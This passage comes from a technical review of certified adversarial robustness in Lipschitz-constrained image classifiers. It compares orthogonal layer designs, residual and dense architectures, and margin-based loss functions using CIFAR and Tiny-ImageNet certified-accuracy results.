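where the positive numbers qᵢ are learnable. This also removes the need for the power method. Araujo and colleagues were after a common framework, because spectral normalization, orthogonal layers, AOL and CPL pursued the same goal from derivations that had little in common.

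Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer, from the same year, places the activation between two weight matrices. Up to a constant factor, it computes AᵀΨσ(Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), where Ψ is a learnable diagonal matrix. A and B are blocks of a larger matrix that the Cayley formula makes orthogonal, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer, including the activation.

### The block reflector

Lai and colleagues designed the BRO layer to replace SOC and LOT, which they considered the best orthogonal layers available. Both rely on iterative approximations that can go wrong in practice, SOC is slow to run, and LOT is slow and memory-hungry to train. BRO uses an exact formula:

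W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

V has m rows and n columns, with n smaller than m. The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of V span. Subtracting this projection once would remove that part of the vector, so subtracting it twice, as W does, reverses that part's sign. W is therefore a reflection, with n eigenvalues equal to −1 and the other m − n equal to 1. If V were square, W would equal −I whatever its values, and the layer could learn nothing.

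The layer only has to invert an n×n matrix, and on CIFAR-10 Lai and colleagues set n to half the number of channels. Like the Cayley layer, it applies its formula separately at each frequency in the Fourier domain. In return for the smaller inversion, the layer is less general. Each BRO layer is a reflection, which is its own inverse, so no single layer can represent, say, a rotation by 30 degrees, although two reflections in a row can. Lai and colleagues tested whether this limit hurts deep networks, and found BRO networks competitive with SOC and LOT networks.

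The orthogonal layers described so far all compute an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at each training step. LipNeXt instead updates the orthogonal matrices directly. Hu and colleagues explain that this mattered mainly for scaling up.

### Changes to the last layer and the activation

Singla and colleagues left SOC's convolutions alone and changed the parts around them. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per class, and an orthogonal last layer requires these rows to be perpendicular. When training turns one row to raise the score of its class, it has to move the other rows as well, which can undo what they have learned. The constraint is also unnecessary. If everything before the last layer is 1-Lipschitz, the difference between the scores of classes l and i can change no faster than the distance between their rows, ‖w_l − wᵢ‖. The certified radius is then the smallest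 value, over all rivals i, of

(f_l − fᵢ)/‖w_l − wᵢ‖.

For perpendicular rows of length 1, the denominator is √2 and the formula reduces to the usual certificate. Singla and colleagues kept the rows at length 1 but did not require them to be perpendicular.

On CIFAR-100, where the last layer has a hundred rows, this raised a 15-layer network's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 28.8% to 33.5%, and its clean accuracy by 4.8 points. On CIFAR-10, where only ten rows have to be kept perpendicular, it brought no significant gain, and the paper's main results don't include it.

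They also generalized the MinMax activation. Swapping two values is a reflection across the diagonal, which MinMax applies only when the pair is out of order. Their Householder activation learns the angle of the mirror for each pair of channels:

σ(z) = z if vᵀz > 0, and (I − 2vvᵀ)z otherwise,

where v is the unit vector perpendicular to the mirror. The two cases agree on the mirror itself, so the function has no jumps. Singla and colleagues proved that a length-preserving function made of two linear pieces has to change by such a reflection at the boundary if it is to be continuous.

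On CIFAR-10 the new activation helped mostly in networks that were too deep to train well:

| Layers in the network | MinMax | Householder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| 15 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| 20 | 61.9 | 61.8 |
| 25 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| 30 | 59.1 | 59.9 |
| 35 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
| 40 | 54.4 | 58.1 |

The 40-layer network gained 3.7 points of certified accuracy at 36/255 but remained worse than a five-layer network with MinMax. The best result at any depth rose only from 61.87% to 61.92%. At 108/255, the activation made no real difference to the 20-layer network either, so that network's five-point gain came from the added loss term.

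### Layers under equal conditions

The papers that introduced these layers don't show how much each layer contributed. Meunier and colleagues, for example, wrote that CPL was too different from SOC and Cayley to compare on the same architecture. They retrained SOC networks and the best Cayley network, but copied the results for the improved SOC networks from Singla and colleagues, whose code was not yet public. The largest CPL network is almost nine times the size of the improved SOC-20, so its 1.8-point lead could come from the layer, the size or the training.

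Three later studies held more of these factors fixed. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) compared seven layers with the same training time. Lai and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a modern network, and Hu and colleagues replaced the dense layers of CHORD LiResNet. The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, next to an early result for each layer obtained without generated images.

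| Layer | Early result | Equal training time | Exchanged convolutions | Exchanged dense layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | 58.3 | 61.5 | – | – |
| Norm penalty (GloRo) | 58.4 | – | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Cayley | 61.4 | 61.1 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| SOC, or matrix exponential | 61.9 | 66.3 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| AOL | 64.0 | 61.5 | – | 75.4 |
| LOT | 64.3 | 64.6 | 76.4 | – |
| CPL | 64.4 | 65.2 | – | – |
| SLL | 64.8 or 65.8 | 62.8 | 76.8 | 75.6 |
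| Sandwich | – | – | – | 76.1 |
| Cholesky (CHORD for dense layers) | – | – | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| BRO | 70.6 | – | 78.3 | – |

Prach and colleagues tested every type of layer in the same plain convolutional network, with MinMax activations and the same loss function. They trained the network in four sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, for 2, 10 or 24 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. Because training time was fixed, slower layers got fewer passes over the data. For every combination of layer, size and dataset, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay and kept the best. The table shows each layer at its best size after 24 hours of training.

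SOC came first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, LOT on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and CPL on Imagenette, which has larger images from only ten classes. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall. It certified almost as many CIFAR-10 images as SOC and trains only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution, while SOC takes about three times as long. The largest LOT network didn't fit into 80 gigabytes of memory.

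On CIFAR-10, SOC scores 5.2 points higher than Cayley. This may be partly because some layers can pass their input through unchanged more easily than others. CPL, SLL and SOC have a skip connection, and their best results average 64.8%. AOL and LOT have no skip connection but start training as the identity, and average 63.1%. BCOP and Cayley have neither feature and average 61.3%. Prach and colleagues suggest that alternating MinMax with layers far from the identity reduces the variation in the signal. The evidence did not support two other explanations. Layers that can shrink their input showed no sign of vanishing gradients, and slow layers did not do worse because they had seen less data.

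This pattern is based on only seven layers, and SLL doesn't fit it well. Despite its skip connection, SLL only tied with Cayley on CIFAR-100 and did worse than BCOP. BRO, which the study doesn't include, also has the form of x minus a correction.

The same study also indirectly shows how much design and training choices other than the layer matter. Singla and colleagues had certified 61.9% with a 20-layer SOC network and MinMax activations. Prach and colleagues certified 66.3% with the same layer and activation but a different architecture, loss and training choices. This 4.4-point difference is almost as large as the one between the best and worst layers.

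### Layers in modern networks

Lai and colleagues trained the CHORD LiResNet architecture with their own loss function and four million generated images, changing only the convolutional layers between models. Certified accuracy at 36/255 varied by 1.9 points, from 76.4% to 78.3%. BRO, SOC and the norm penalty were within 0.2 points of one another, less than the sampling error of about 0.4 points. At 108/255, these three methods and Cayley all had certified accuracies between 54.1% and 54.5%.

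Even the spread of 1.9 points is hard to attribute to the type of layer alone, because memory limits forced Lai and colleagues to use fewer of the layers that need more memory. The network with LOT has two convolutional backbone layers and those with Cayley and Cholesky have six, compared with twelve for the others. Cayley still beat SLL by 0.9 points with half as many of these layers. LOT may have come last more because of its memory use than because of the functions it can represent.

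In a second test, Lai and colleagues compared SOC, LOT and BRO on CIFAR-100 using smaller networks, all ten layers deep. At the greatest width, SOC certified 35.5% of the images, LOT 36.1% and BRO 36.7%. LOT beat SOC at all three widths, whereas Prach and colleagues had found SOC 2.4 points ahead of LOT on the same dataset. The order of Cayley and SLL also reverses between studies. Because these rankings change with the architecture and the training recipe, they are weak evidence that one layer is better in general.

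The dense layers made slightly more difference. Hu and colleagues tried seven kinds of dense layer in CHORD LiResNet, keeping the norm penalty on its convolutions and training on real and generated images. Certified accuracy ranged from 75.4% with AOL to 78.1% with either CHORD or the matrix exponential. The three orthogonal layers did best, the norm penalty came next at 77.0%, and the layers that only guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 came last. The matrix exponential was already in use in 2021, but CHORD was faster, taking 32 seconds per pass over the data compared with 51.

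The norm penalty seems to suit convolutions better than wide dense layers because the power method needs more iterations to give a reliable training signal when its vectors are longer. For a convolution, that length depends only on the small kernel. The network with penalized dense layers started slowly and overtook those with SLL and Sandwich layers only after roughly 300 to 600 passes over the data. A shorter training run would have ranked it last or nearly last.

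### The share of the rise

Layer choice made the largest difference in these studies in the plain networks of Prach and colleagues, where SOC scored 5.2 points higher than Cayley and 4.8 points higher than BCOP, the oldest of their layers. If the full 4.8-point gain over BCOP carried over to modern networks, better layers would explain about a quarter of the twenty points between BCOP and BRONet.

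The gain from better enforcement probably doesn't all carry over. In Hu and colleagues' step-by-step account of CHORD LiResNet, certified accuracy rises from 70.0% to 78.1%. Orthogonalizing the existing dense layers near the end of the network added 1.1 points, and replacing eight added dense layers with CHORD layers added another 1.1. The other 5.9 points came from adding those eight layers and making better use of generated images. Replacing the norm penalty on the convolutions with BRO then added 0.2 points, bringing the total from better enforcement to 2.4.

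On ImageNet, BRO raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.5 points, from 37.1% to 37.6%. This gain is less likely to be noise than the one on CIFAR-10 because ImageNet's test set is larger. But it is less than a quarter of the 2.3 points by which BRONet beat the retrained CHORD LiResNet. A new loss function contributed 1.3 points.

The norm penalty's results also seem to have improved mostly for reasons other than better enforcement of the bound. In 2021, a network with two million parameters trained with the penalty certified 58.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Four years later, a network with 83 million parameters that used the penalty on its convolutions certified 78.1%. Orthogonal dense layers account for perhaps two points of that roughly 20-point gain. Cayley and SOC each gained about 16 points between their early results and those with the modern recipe, without any change to their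 formulas.

These estimates could be somewhat low. CHORD LiResNet's developers tuned its design around the norm penalty, and other layers might do better with their own recipes. Prach and colleagues tuned each layer separately and found the widest spread between layers. A fixed recipe also captures little of the benefit of an efficient layer, part of which is counted instead as a gain from network size. Hu and colleagues left their convolutions unorthogonalized because the Fourier transforms would have taken too much computation in a large network, and LOT used so much memory that it was limited to two backbone layers, while BRO could have twelve.

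## How much did wider and deeper residual networks add on CIFAR-10?

An ordinary network of moderate size can fit nearly all of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but Lipschitz networks have trouble doing so. Hu and colleagues note that LiResNet lacks the capacity to overfit the training set even with 49 million parameters, nearly a thousand per training image. In 2026 Hu and colleagues still counted underfitting on small datasets among the main criticisms of Lipschitz-based certification. The usual remedy is a larger network, but Lipschitz networks gained little from extra layers until 2023, when LiResNet introduced a residual block with a tight Lipschitz bound. Large dense layers then brought a further gain, about half of which depends on generated images.

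### Depth before LiResNet

With MinMax activations, the SOC networks of Singla and colleagues did best at 20 layers. At 40 layers, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 7.5 points lower, and clean accuracy fell from 76.9% to 71.6%. Vanishing gradients probably did not cause the drop, because both the layers and the activation preserve the gradient's length.

According to Hu and colleagues, the papers that introduced the Cayley and SOC layers found that residual networks certified fewer CIFAR-10 images than plain convolutional networks. Residual networks were an obvious alternative to try because skip connections had made very deep networks practical in ordinary training.

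CPL, whose layers have a skip connection, was a partial exception. In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, certified accuracy rose from 62.3% for a network with 20 convolutional layers to 64.4% for one with 120, which took more than seven times as long per pass over the data. The larger network also had more channels and 15 dense layers instead of 7, each twice as wide. These dense layers hold nearly all of its 236 million parameters, so the gain may not come from depth. In a separate test, narrow CPL networks with up to 1,000 convolutional layers trained stably, but the deepest ones were no more accurate.

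Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded set of inputs. But the proof sets no limit on the size of the network, and Brau and colleagues know of no extension to functions with several outputs, such as the ten class scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Why the usual bound is loose

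An ordinary residual block computes

r(x) = x + g(x),

where the branch g usually consists of two or three layers with activations between them. The constants of the skip connection and the branch add up, so if g has Lipschitz constant K, two inputs that differ by d give outputs that differ by at most (1 + K)‖d‖.

The difference reaches this length only if the branch's contribution points in the same direction as d. Hu and colleagues consider this unlikely, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. For example, a 16×16 feature map with 256 channels has 65,536 values, and the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.004. If the two contributions are perpendicular, their combined length is √(1 + K²)·‖d‖. With K = 1, the block then stretches differences by a factor of 1.41, while the bound is 2. Over twelve blocks, the stretch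 multiplies to 64 and the bound to 4,096, so the bound makes the certified radius 64 times too small.

This argument is only a heuristic, because the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst direction, not a typical one, and trained weights are not random. If g copied its input, for instance, 1 + K would be exact. The bound also makes training harder, because training can lower 1 + K only by reducing K, and a block with a small K does little more than pass on its input. Every useful block therefore raises the bound, even if the block's true Lipschitz constant is 1.

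LiResNet moves the activation out of the branch and leaves a single convolution there:

r(x) = x + Conv(x).

Copying the input is a convolution whose kernel, Δ, has a 1 at the centre for each channel's connection to itself and zeros everywhere else. If W is the kernel of Conv, the whole block is one convolution with kernel W + Δ, and the power method can estimate its norm directly. This estimate accounts for any cancellation between the skip connection and the branch.

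Suppose a residual block rotates pairs of channels by 90 degrees. Rotation preserves length, so the block's true Lipschitz constant is 1. The branch has to compute the rotated vector minus the original, which is √2 times as long as the input, so the usual bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. For twelve such blocks in a row, the usual bound exceeds 39,000, while the norm of each combined kernel is still 1.

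LiResNet's blocks are linear, so the network applies a MinMax activation after each one. A convolution first turns the 32×32 image into a 16×16 feature map, which then passes through the stack of blocks. A "neck" converts the final feature map into 2,048 values, and the last layer computes the class scores from these. Hu and colleagues also divide each branch's output by the square root of the number of blocks, so each block changes its input less in a deeper network.

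W + Δ is itself a kernel, so a linear block can compute only what an ordinary convolution can. But the block is easier to train because its skip connection helps gradients reach the early layers.

### The depth test

Hu and colleagues trained three kinds of network at three depths to find out whether the new block was responsible for LiResNet's results. They gave every network 256 channels, used the norm penalty to control the Lipschitz bound, and trained with EMMA, a loss introduced in the same paper. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, with clean accuracy in brackets.

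| Blocks | Plain convolutional network | Ordinary residual network | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 (77.9) | 60.3 (74.2) | 65.5 (79.9) |
| 12 | 59.2 (72.5) | 60.0 (74.0) | 66.3 (80.4) |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1 (73.9) | 66.6 (81.0) |

The plain network lost almost five points when its depth doubled, and its training failed at 18 blocks. A plain network with 12 convolutions can represent the same functions as a LiResNet with 12 linear blocks, so the seven-point gap between them must come from training.

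The ordinary residual network trained at every depth but gained nothing from the extra blocks. This would be expected if the 1 + K bound forces each branch to stay small. The comparison also favors this network, because each of its blocks contains two convolutions. When both networks have 12 convolutions, LiResNet certifies 66.3% and the ordinary residual network 60.3%.

LiResNet was the only one of the three to improve with depth, though it gained just 1.1 points between 6 and 18 blocks. The increases from one depth to the next are close to the sampling error, but the same pattern appears on CIFAR-100, where LiResNet rises from 37.2% to 38.0% and the ordinary residual network stays at about 33.5%.

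The plain network with six blocks is a strong baseline. Its 64.0% is 5.6 points higher than the 58.4% that Leino and colleagues certified in 2021 with the norm penalty and a much smaller plain network. Neither network has skip connections, so the gain must come from the greater width, the loss function and the rest of the training recipe. LiResNet's best result in the depth test is only 2.6 points higher than this baseline.

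Hu and colleagues also tested the linear block in a modified transformer, a type of network that alternates between mixing information across positions and processing each position separately. Transformers normally mix positions by attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. One replacement is a spatial MLP, which gives each position a weighted sum of all positions, with weights that stay fixed after training. Replacing the ordinary residual block that processes each position separately with a linear one raised certified accuracy from 62.6% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.7% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100. Both CIFAR-10 results are below that of the six-block LiResNet.

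### Larger LiResNets

The smallest LiResNet in the paper's main comparison has 6 blocks, 128 channels and 5 million parameters. It certifies 64.4% of CIFAR-10, the same as the largest CPL network, which has 47 times as many parameters. The largest LiResNet has 12 blocks, 512 channels and 49 million parameters, and certifies 66.9%. Clean accuracy rises from 78.7% to 81.3%. The tenfold increase in size added 2.5 points of certified accuracy, but the two networks differ in both depth and width, so this comparison can't separate the effects of each.

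Other tests varied only the width or only the depth. With 12 blocks, certified accuracy rose from 64.6% at 64 channels to 65.6% at 128, 66.3% at 256 and 66.9% at 512. Each doubling of the channels quadrupled the weights in each block, and the last one added only 0.6 points. With 256 channels, going from 18 to 30 blocks raised certified accuracy from 66.6% to 66.9%, the same as 12 blocks with 512 channels, and six more blocks added nothing.

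Hu and colleagues also replaced the linear blocks in the 12-block, 512-channel architecture with SLL layers. Certified accuracy fell to 59.5%, below the 65.8% or 64.8% that papers list for SLL's own network of 236 million parameters. Hu and colleagues infer that SLL's earlier record came more from the size of that network, which has many wide dense layers, than from the way the SLL layer bounds its Lipschitz constant.

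The inference about size is plausible, but 59.5% probably understates what the SLL layer can do. When Lai and colleagues replaced the convolutions in CHORD LiResNet, SLL scored only 1.3 points below the norm penalty, and Prach and colleagues reached 62.8% certified accuracy with SLL in a plain network.

Hu and colleagues later discovered that the public implementation of SLL did not satisfy its Lipschitz bound, and they used a corrected version in their 2024 comparison. Such an error might explain why papers report two sets of certified accuracies for SLL on CIFAR-10 but only one clean accuracy, because correcting a Lipschitz constant that was too low would lower the certified accuracies without changing any predictions. It would not explain why papers also report different clean accuracies on CIFAR-100.

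### Adding dense layers

LiResNet had nearly stopped improving with size by 12 blocks and 512 channels. In the CHORD LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues suggest that stacking more copies of the same block is an inefficient way to add capacity. Looseness in each block's bound multiplies across blocks, so training constrains a very deep network more than its true slope requires. They therefore tried other kinds of layer, starting from the largest LiResNet and training on both real and generated images. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255.

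| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| LiResNet with 8 spatial MLPs after the last convolution | 70.2 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet with a spatial MLP after every convolution | 70.3 | 41.7 |
| LiResNet with 16 dense layers | 73.7 | 44.0 |
| LiResNet with 8 dense layers | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| The same, with Cholesky orthogonalization in the neck | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| The same, with CHORD layers as the 8 dense layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |

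A better way of using generated images then raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 78.1%.

Spatial MLPs let distant parts of the image interact, which a small convolution kernel can't do directly, but they added only 0.2 to 0.3 points. A lack of parameters may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it. A 16×16 feature map has 256 positions, so a spatial MLP has just 256 × 256 weights, or about 66,000. Hu and colleagues also divided the channels into up to 32 groups with separate weights, which raises the number to up to 2.1 million per layer, but this made no great difference.

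Dense layers were far more effective. Eight of them, placed just before the layer that computes the class scores, added 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, more than LiResNet had gained on real images from a tenfold increase in size. Each dense layer connects 2,048 values to 2,048 others and so has 4.2 million weights. The eight increase the network's size from 49 million to about 83 million parameters.

Dense layers add little computation because they use each weight once per image, while a convolution reuses its weights at every position. A linear block with 512 channels and a 3×3 kernel has 2.4 million weights and needs about 600 million multiplications per image. A dense layer has almost twice as many weights but needs only 4.2 million multiplications.

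The success of the dense layers is some evidence against the idea that deep LiResNets are held back by the looseness of each layer's bound multiplying across layers. The first eight dense layers used the same norm penalty as the convolutions, so they also added factors to the product of bounds, yet accuracy rose. The kind of layer seems to matter as well as the number of layers.

In ordinary training, large dense layers tend to overfit. A network can fit a mislabeled or unusual training image by making its scores change steeply around that image, and extra weights make this easier. A Lipschitz bound prevents such steep changes however many weights the network has, so Hu and colleagues argue that dense layers can add capacity without causing much overfitting. Their result with 16 dense layers fits this explanation, since going from eight to 16 added 34 million parameters without lowering accuracy.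 But accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, and they kept eight.

### Cholesky orthogonalization

The remaining two steps, worth 1.1 points each, made the dense layers orthogonal with the Cholesky formula W = L⁻¹V, where VVᵀ = LLᵀ. The rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1, because

WWᵀ = L⁻¹VVᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = L⁻¹LLᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I.

For example, let V have the rows (3, 4) and (5, 0). Both have length 5 and their inner product is 15, so L has the rows (5, 0) and (3, 4). Because L is triangular, one can solve LW = V for W one row at a time, starting with the first. The first row is (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8). For the second, subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 0) leaves (3.2, −2.4), and dividing by 4 gives (0.8, −0.6). As in the Gram–Schmidt procedure, this removes each row's overlap with the earlier rows, then scales the result to length 1.

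The dense layer in the neck turns a longer list of values into 2,048 values, so its matrix has fewer rows than columns. Such a layer can't preserve the length of every input, but if its rows are perpendicular and have length 1, it never increases an input's length.

The eight added dense layers became CHORD layers, which orthogonalize I + V. When V is small, the layer behaves much like a residual block whose branch contributes little. Unlike the block's branch, V can grow without raising the layer's Lipschitz constant above 1.

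### The gain without generated images

The dense layers and their orthogonalization together added 5.6 points, but every network in that comparison trained on both real and generated images. With real images alone, CHORD LiResNet reaches a certified accuracy of 69.2%, or 69.8% in the rerun by Lai and colleagues. That is only 2.3 to 2.9 points more than LiResNet.

The larger network also benefits more from generated images. Adding a million of them raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by about three points and CHORD LiResNet's by 6.4. This suggests that, despite the Lipschitz bound, dense layers overfit to some extent when trained on only 50,000 images. Part of the gap may come from a difference in training, because Hu and colleagues raised the largest radius in the training loss from 72/255 to 108/255 for CHORD LiResNet, which probably reduced its accuracy at 36/255.

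On real images, certified accuracy rises from 64.0% for the best plain network to 66.9% for LiResNet and between 69.2% and 69.8% for CHORD LiResNet, so the changes in architecture add between five and six points. If the gain from dense layers is measured with generated images instead, the total is about 8.5 points, including 2.2 from orthogonalization.

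## How much did better loss functions add?

On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, better loss functions added between zero and 1.3 points of certified accuracy in direct comparisons. On datasets with more classes, the gains reached about two points. The choice of loss matters far more at 108/255, where changing only the loss settings raised one network's certified accuracy by 15 points but lowered its clean accuracy by seven. Much of the apparent progress at large radii therefore came from trading clean accuracy for robustness.

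### Why cross-entropy leaves margins small

Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, exp(fᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) for class i, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p. With two classes, this size is 1/(1 + e^M), where the margin M is the correct score minus the other score, so the gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

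The fading gradient does not reduce clean accuracy, because any positive margin gives the right label. But in a 1-Lipschitz network the certified radius is proportional to the margin, so an image whose gradient has faded keeps a small radius. Singla and colleagues argue that cross-entropy stops enlarging margins once the loss is small, even if the network has the capacity for larger ones. Their 20-layer network with MinMax activations and plain cross-entropy certified only half as many CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255 as at 36/255.

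How early the push fades depends on the scale of the scores. A radius of 108/255 requires a margin of about 0.6, where the strength of the push is still 0.35. Multiplying the scores by ten before the softmax reduces the strength at the same radius to 0.0025, so the image has almost no effect on training. Cross-entropy does not tie this scale to the radius used in the test.

The most direct remedy is a hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − M), which is zero once the image is certified at radius ε and positive otherwise. Brau and colleagues describe Tsuzuku and colleagues' loss as a smooth version of this hinge loss.

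### An offset and a temperature

Before applying the softmax, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the target radius and L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The correct class then has to lead by the full margin that the certificate requires. Because L appears in the loss, training can either widen the margin or reduce L. If c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but gives every image the same label.

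Prach and Lampert adapted this loss for AOL, whose layers already guarantee L = 1. Their version has a fixed offset u and a temperature t:

loss = −t · log pₜ, with p = softmax((f − u·y)/t).

Here y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and pₜ is the correct class's probability. Subtracting u from the correct score has the same effect as adding it to all the others. The default offset, √2, is the margin for a certified radius of 1. With a temperature of 1/4, the push stays close to full strength until an image's margin reaches about 0.5.

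They then trained their smallest AOL network on CIFAR-10 with five settings. The table's first column gives the radius, u/√2, that corresponds to the offset u.

| Target radius | Temperature | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
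| 4 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

Raising the target radius from 1/4 to 1 added 14.9 points of certified accuracy at radius 108/255, lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points and left the result at 36/255 almost unchanged. A target of 4 improved only the result at radius 1. A target of 16 gave worse results than a target of 4 in every column.

This experiment changes the offset and the temperature together, so it can't separate their effects. Multiplying both by k is the same, apart from an overall factor, as dividing the network's scores by k. The table therefore also shows the effect of keeping the loss fixed while lowering the network's Lipschitz constant from 16 to 1/16. Brau and colleagues attribute the pattern to temperature, which they say helps at larger radii but reduces clean accuracy more sharply.

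### AOL and SLL at large radii

In 2022, AOL had much higher certified accuracy at radius 108/255 than competing methods. But with a target radius of 1/4, the small AOL network's certified accuracy at 108/255 is only 33.0%, the same as CPL XL's, and its clean accuracy is close to CPL XL's. AOL's lead at 108/255 therefore came mainly from its loss settings. Prach and Lampert attribute AOL's low clean accuracy to training aimed at high robustness.

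SLL shows the same pattern. Its largest network has as many parameters as CPL XL and a closely related layer, but its clean accuracy is 5.2 points lower and its certified accuracy at 108/255 is at least 14 points higher. How quickly certified accuracy declines with the radius seems to depend much more on the training recipe than on the layer. When Lai and colleagues swapped the convolutional layers of CHORD LiResNet and kept the loss the same, certified accuracy at 108/255 was 32 to 34 points below clean accuracy with every layer, including SLL. In the earlier results that they quote for four of these layers, the gap ranges from 26 points for SLL to 43 for Cayley.

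### Certificate regularization

Singla and colleagues kept cross-entropy and subtracted a term that grows with the certified radius:

loss = cross-entropy − γ · max(0, M/√2).

The weight γ is 0.5 in their description of the training setup and 0.1 in their discussion of the results. They first tried subtracting M/√2 for every image. This penalized misclassified images, whose margins are negative, so heavily that the correctly classified ones didn't get large radii. The maximum restricts the term to images the network already classifies correctly.

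Adding the loss term to SOC networks raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at all eight depths tested, from 5 to 40 layers. The gain was 0.3 to 1.1 points at a radius of 36/255, 2.2 to 3.2 points at 72/255 and 4.3 to 5.1 points at 108/255, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points. On CIFAR-100 the gain at 108/255 was smaller, between 0.7 and 1.7 points.

So training with cross-entropy had produced smaller margins than these networks could achieve. The trade-off is favourable at large radii, but it adds little certified accuracy at the usual benchmark radius of 36/255.

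### From one rival to all of them

The GloRo loss of Leino and colleagues adds an extra class for uncertified images. It also keeps the Lipschitz bound small, so its effect is hard to compare with that of the other losses. It has two versions, one based on plain cross-entropy and the other on TRADES, an adversarial training method that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

Both versions act on only one margin per image at each step, the margin over the closest rival class. Hu and colleagues suspected that this is inefficient when there are many classes, because pushing down the closest rival may only make another class the closest, and the next step may undo the progress of the last. To check, they recorded how often an image's closest rival changed from one pass over the data to the next. During the first 100 passes, it changed for more than 30% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, which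 has 200 classes, but for only about 10% of those in CIFAR-10.

Their replacement, EMMA (efficient margin maximization), raises the scores of all rivals at once. Let y be the correct class and Kᵢ the bound on how fast the difference between the scores of y and i can change. The loss is

loss = −log [exp(f_y) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ + εᵢ·Kᵢ)],

where εᵢ is zero for the correct class, and for each rival is the radius that the network can currently certify against it,

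εᵢ = (f_y − fᵢ)/Kᵢ, clipped to lie between 0 and the target ε.

Suppose the correct class has a score of 1.0, every Kᵢ is √2 and the target is 36/255. A rival at 0.5 is further away than the target requires, so its score goes up by the full √2·ε, to 0.7. A rival at 0.9 is too close, so its score goes up only to 1.0, a tie with the correct class. A rival at 1.1 is already ahead, so its εᵢ is zero and its score doesn't change.

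The effective radius thus adapts to each class and image. While a wrong class still scores higher than the true class, its term in the loss is the same as in ordinary cross-entropy, so training first has to get the label right. As the network improves, εᵢ grows until it reaches the target. Training treats εᵢ as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise the adjusted score of a tied class would equal f_y regardless of that class's own score, and the gradient would not lower that score.

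A loss that used the full target radius for every rival class would resemble that of Tsuzuku and colleagues. Hu and colleagues found that such a loss constrains the Lipschitz bound too strongly, so their networks underfitted. Weakening the data augmentation or reducing the target radius led to overfitting instead. The gap between clean and certified accuracy was larger and the overall results were worse, though they give no figures for this comparison. With EMMA, they also raise the target radius gradually, from a tenth of the test radius at the start of training to twice the test radius at the halfway point, and then hold it there.

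The direct comparison is with the TRADES version of the GloRo loss. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Dataset | GloRo with TRADES | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 58.8 (71.7) | 59.2 (72.5) |
| Plain convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 34.0 (53.4) | 35.0 (50.6) |
| Plain convolutional | Tiny-ImageNet | 26.6 (42.2) | 27.4 (40.0) |
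| LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 66.2 (79.6) | 66.3 (80.4) |
| LiResNet | CIFAR-100 | 37.3 (57.8) | 37.8 (54.2) |
| LiResNet | Tiny-ImageNet | 28.8 (45.8) | 30.3 (43.6) |

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the gain in certified accuracy is too small to distinguish from noise. The gain on Tiny-ImageNet is larger, at 1.5 points, as expected from the argument about changing rivals. However, an appendix table lists LiResNet's Tiny-ImageNet result as 30.0%, which would reduce the gain to 1.2 points.

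On the two datasets with more classes, EMMA lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 to 3.6 points, more than it added in certified accuracy. Training against all the other classes at once may have been more efficient, or EMMA may just put more weight on robustness than the TRADES version does. Hu and colleagues report only one setting of each loss, at one radius, so it's unclear from their comparison which explanation is right.

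### Logit annealing

Contrary to Singla and colleagues, Lai and colleagues assume that a Lipschitz network doesn't have spare capacity for larger margins on every image. They therefore think the loss should direct capacity to the images that need it.

They support this with a theorem about the ramp loss, which is 1 for images with a negative margin, 0 for margins above a chosen value τ, and falls in a straight line in between. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of n training images,

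average ramp loss in training ≥ P − 2R − 3√(ln(1/δ)/2n),

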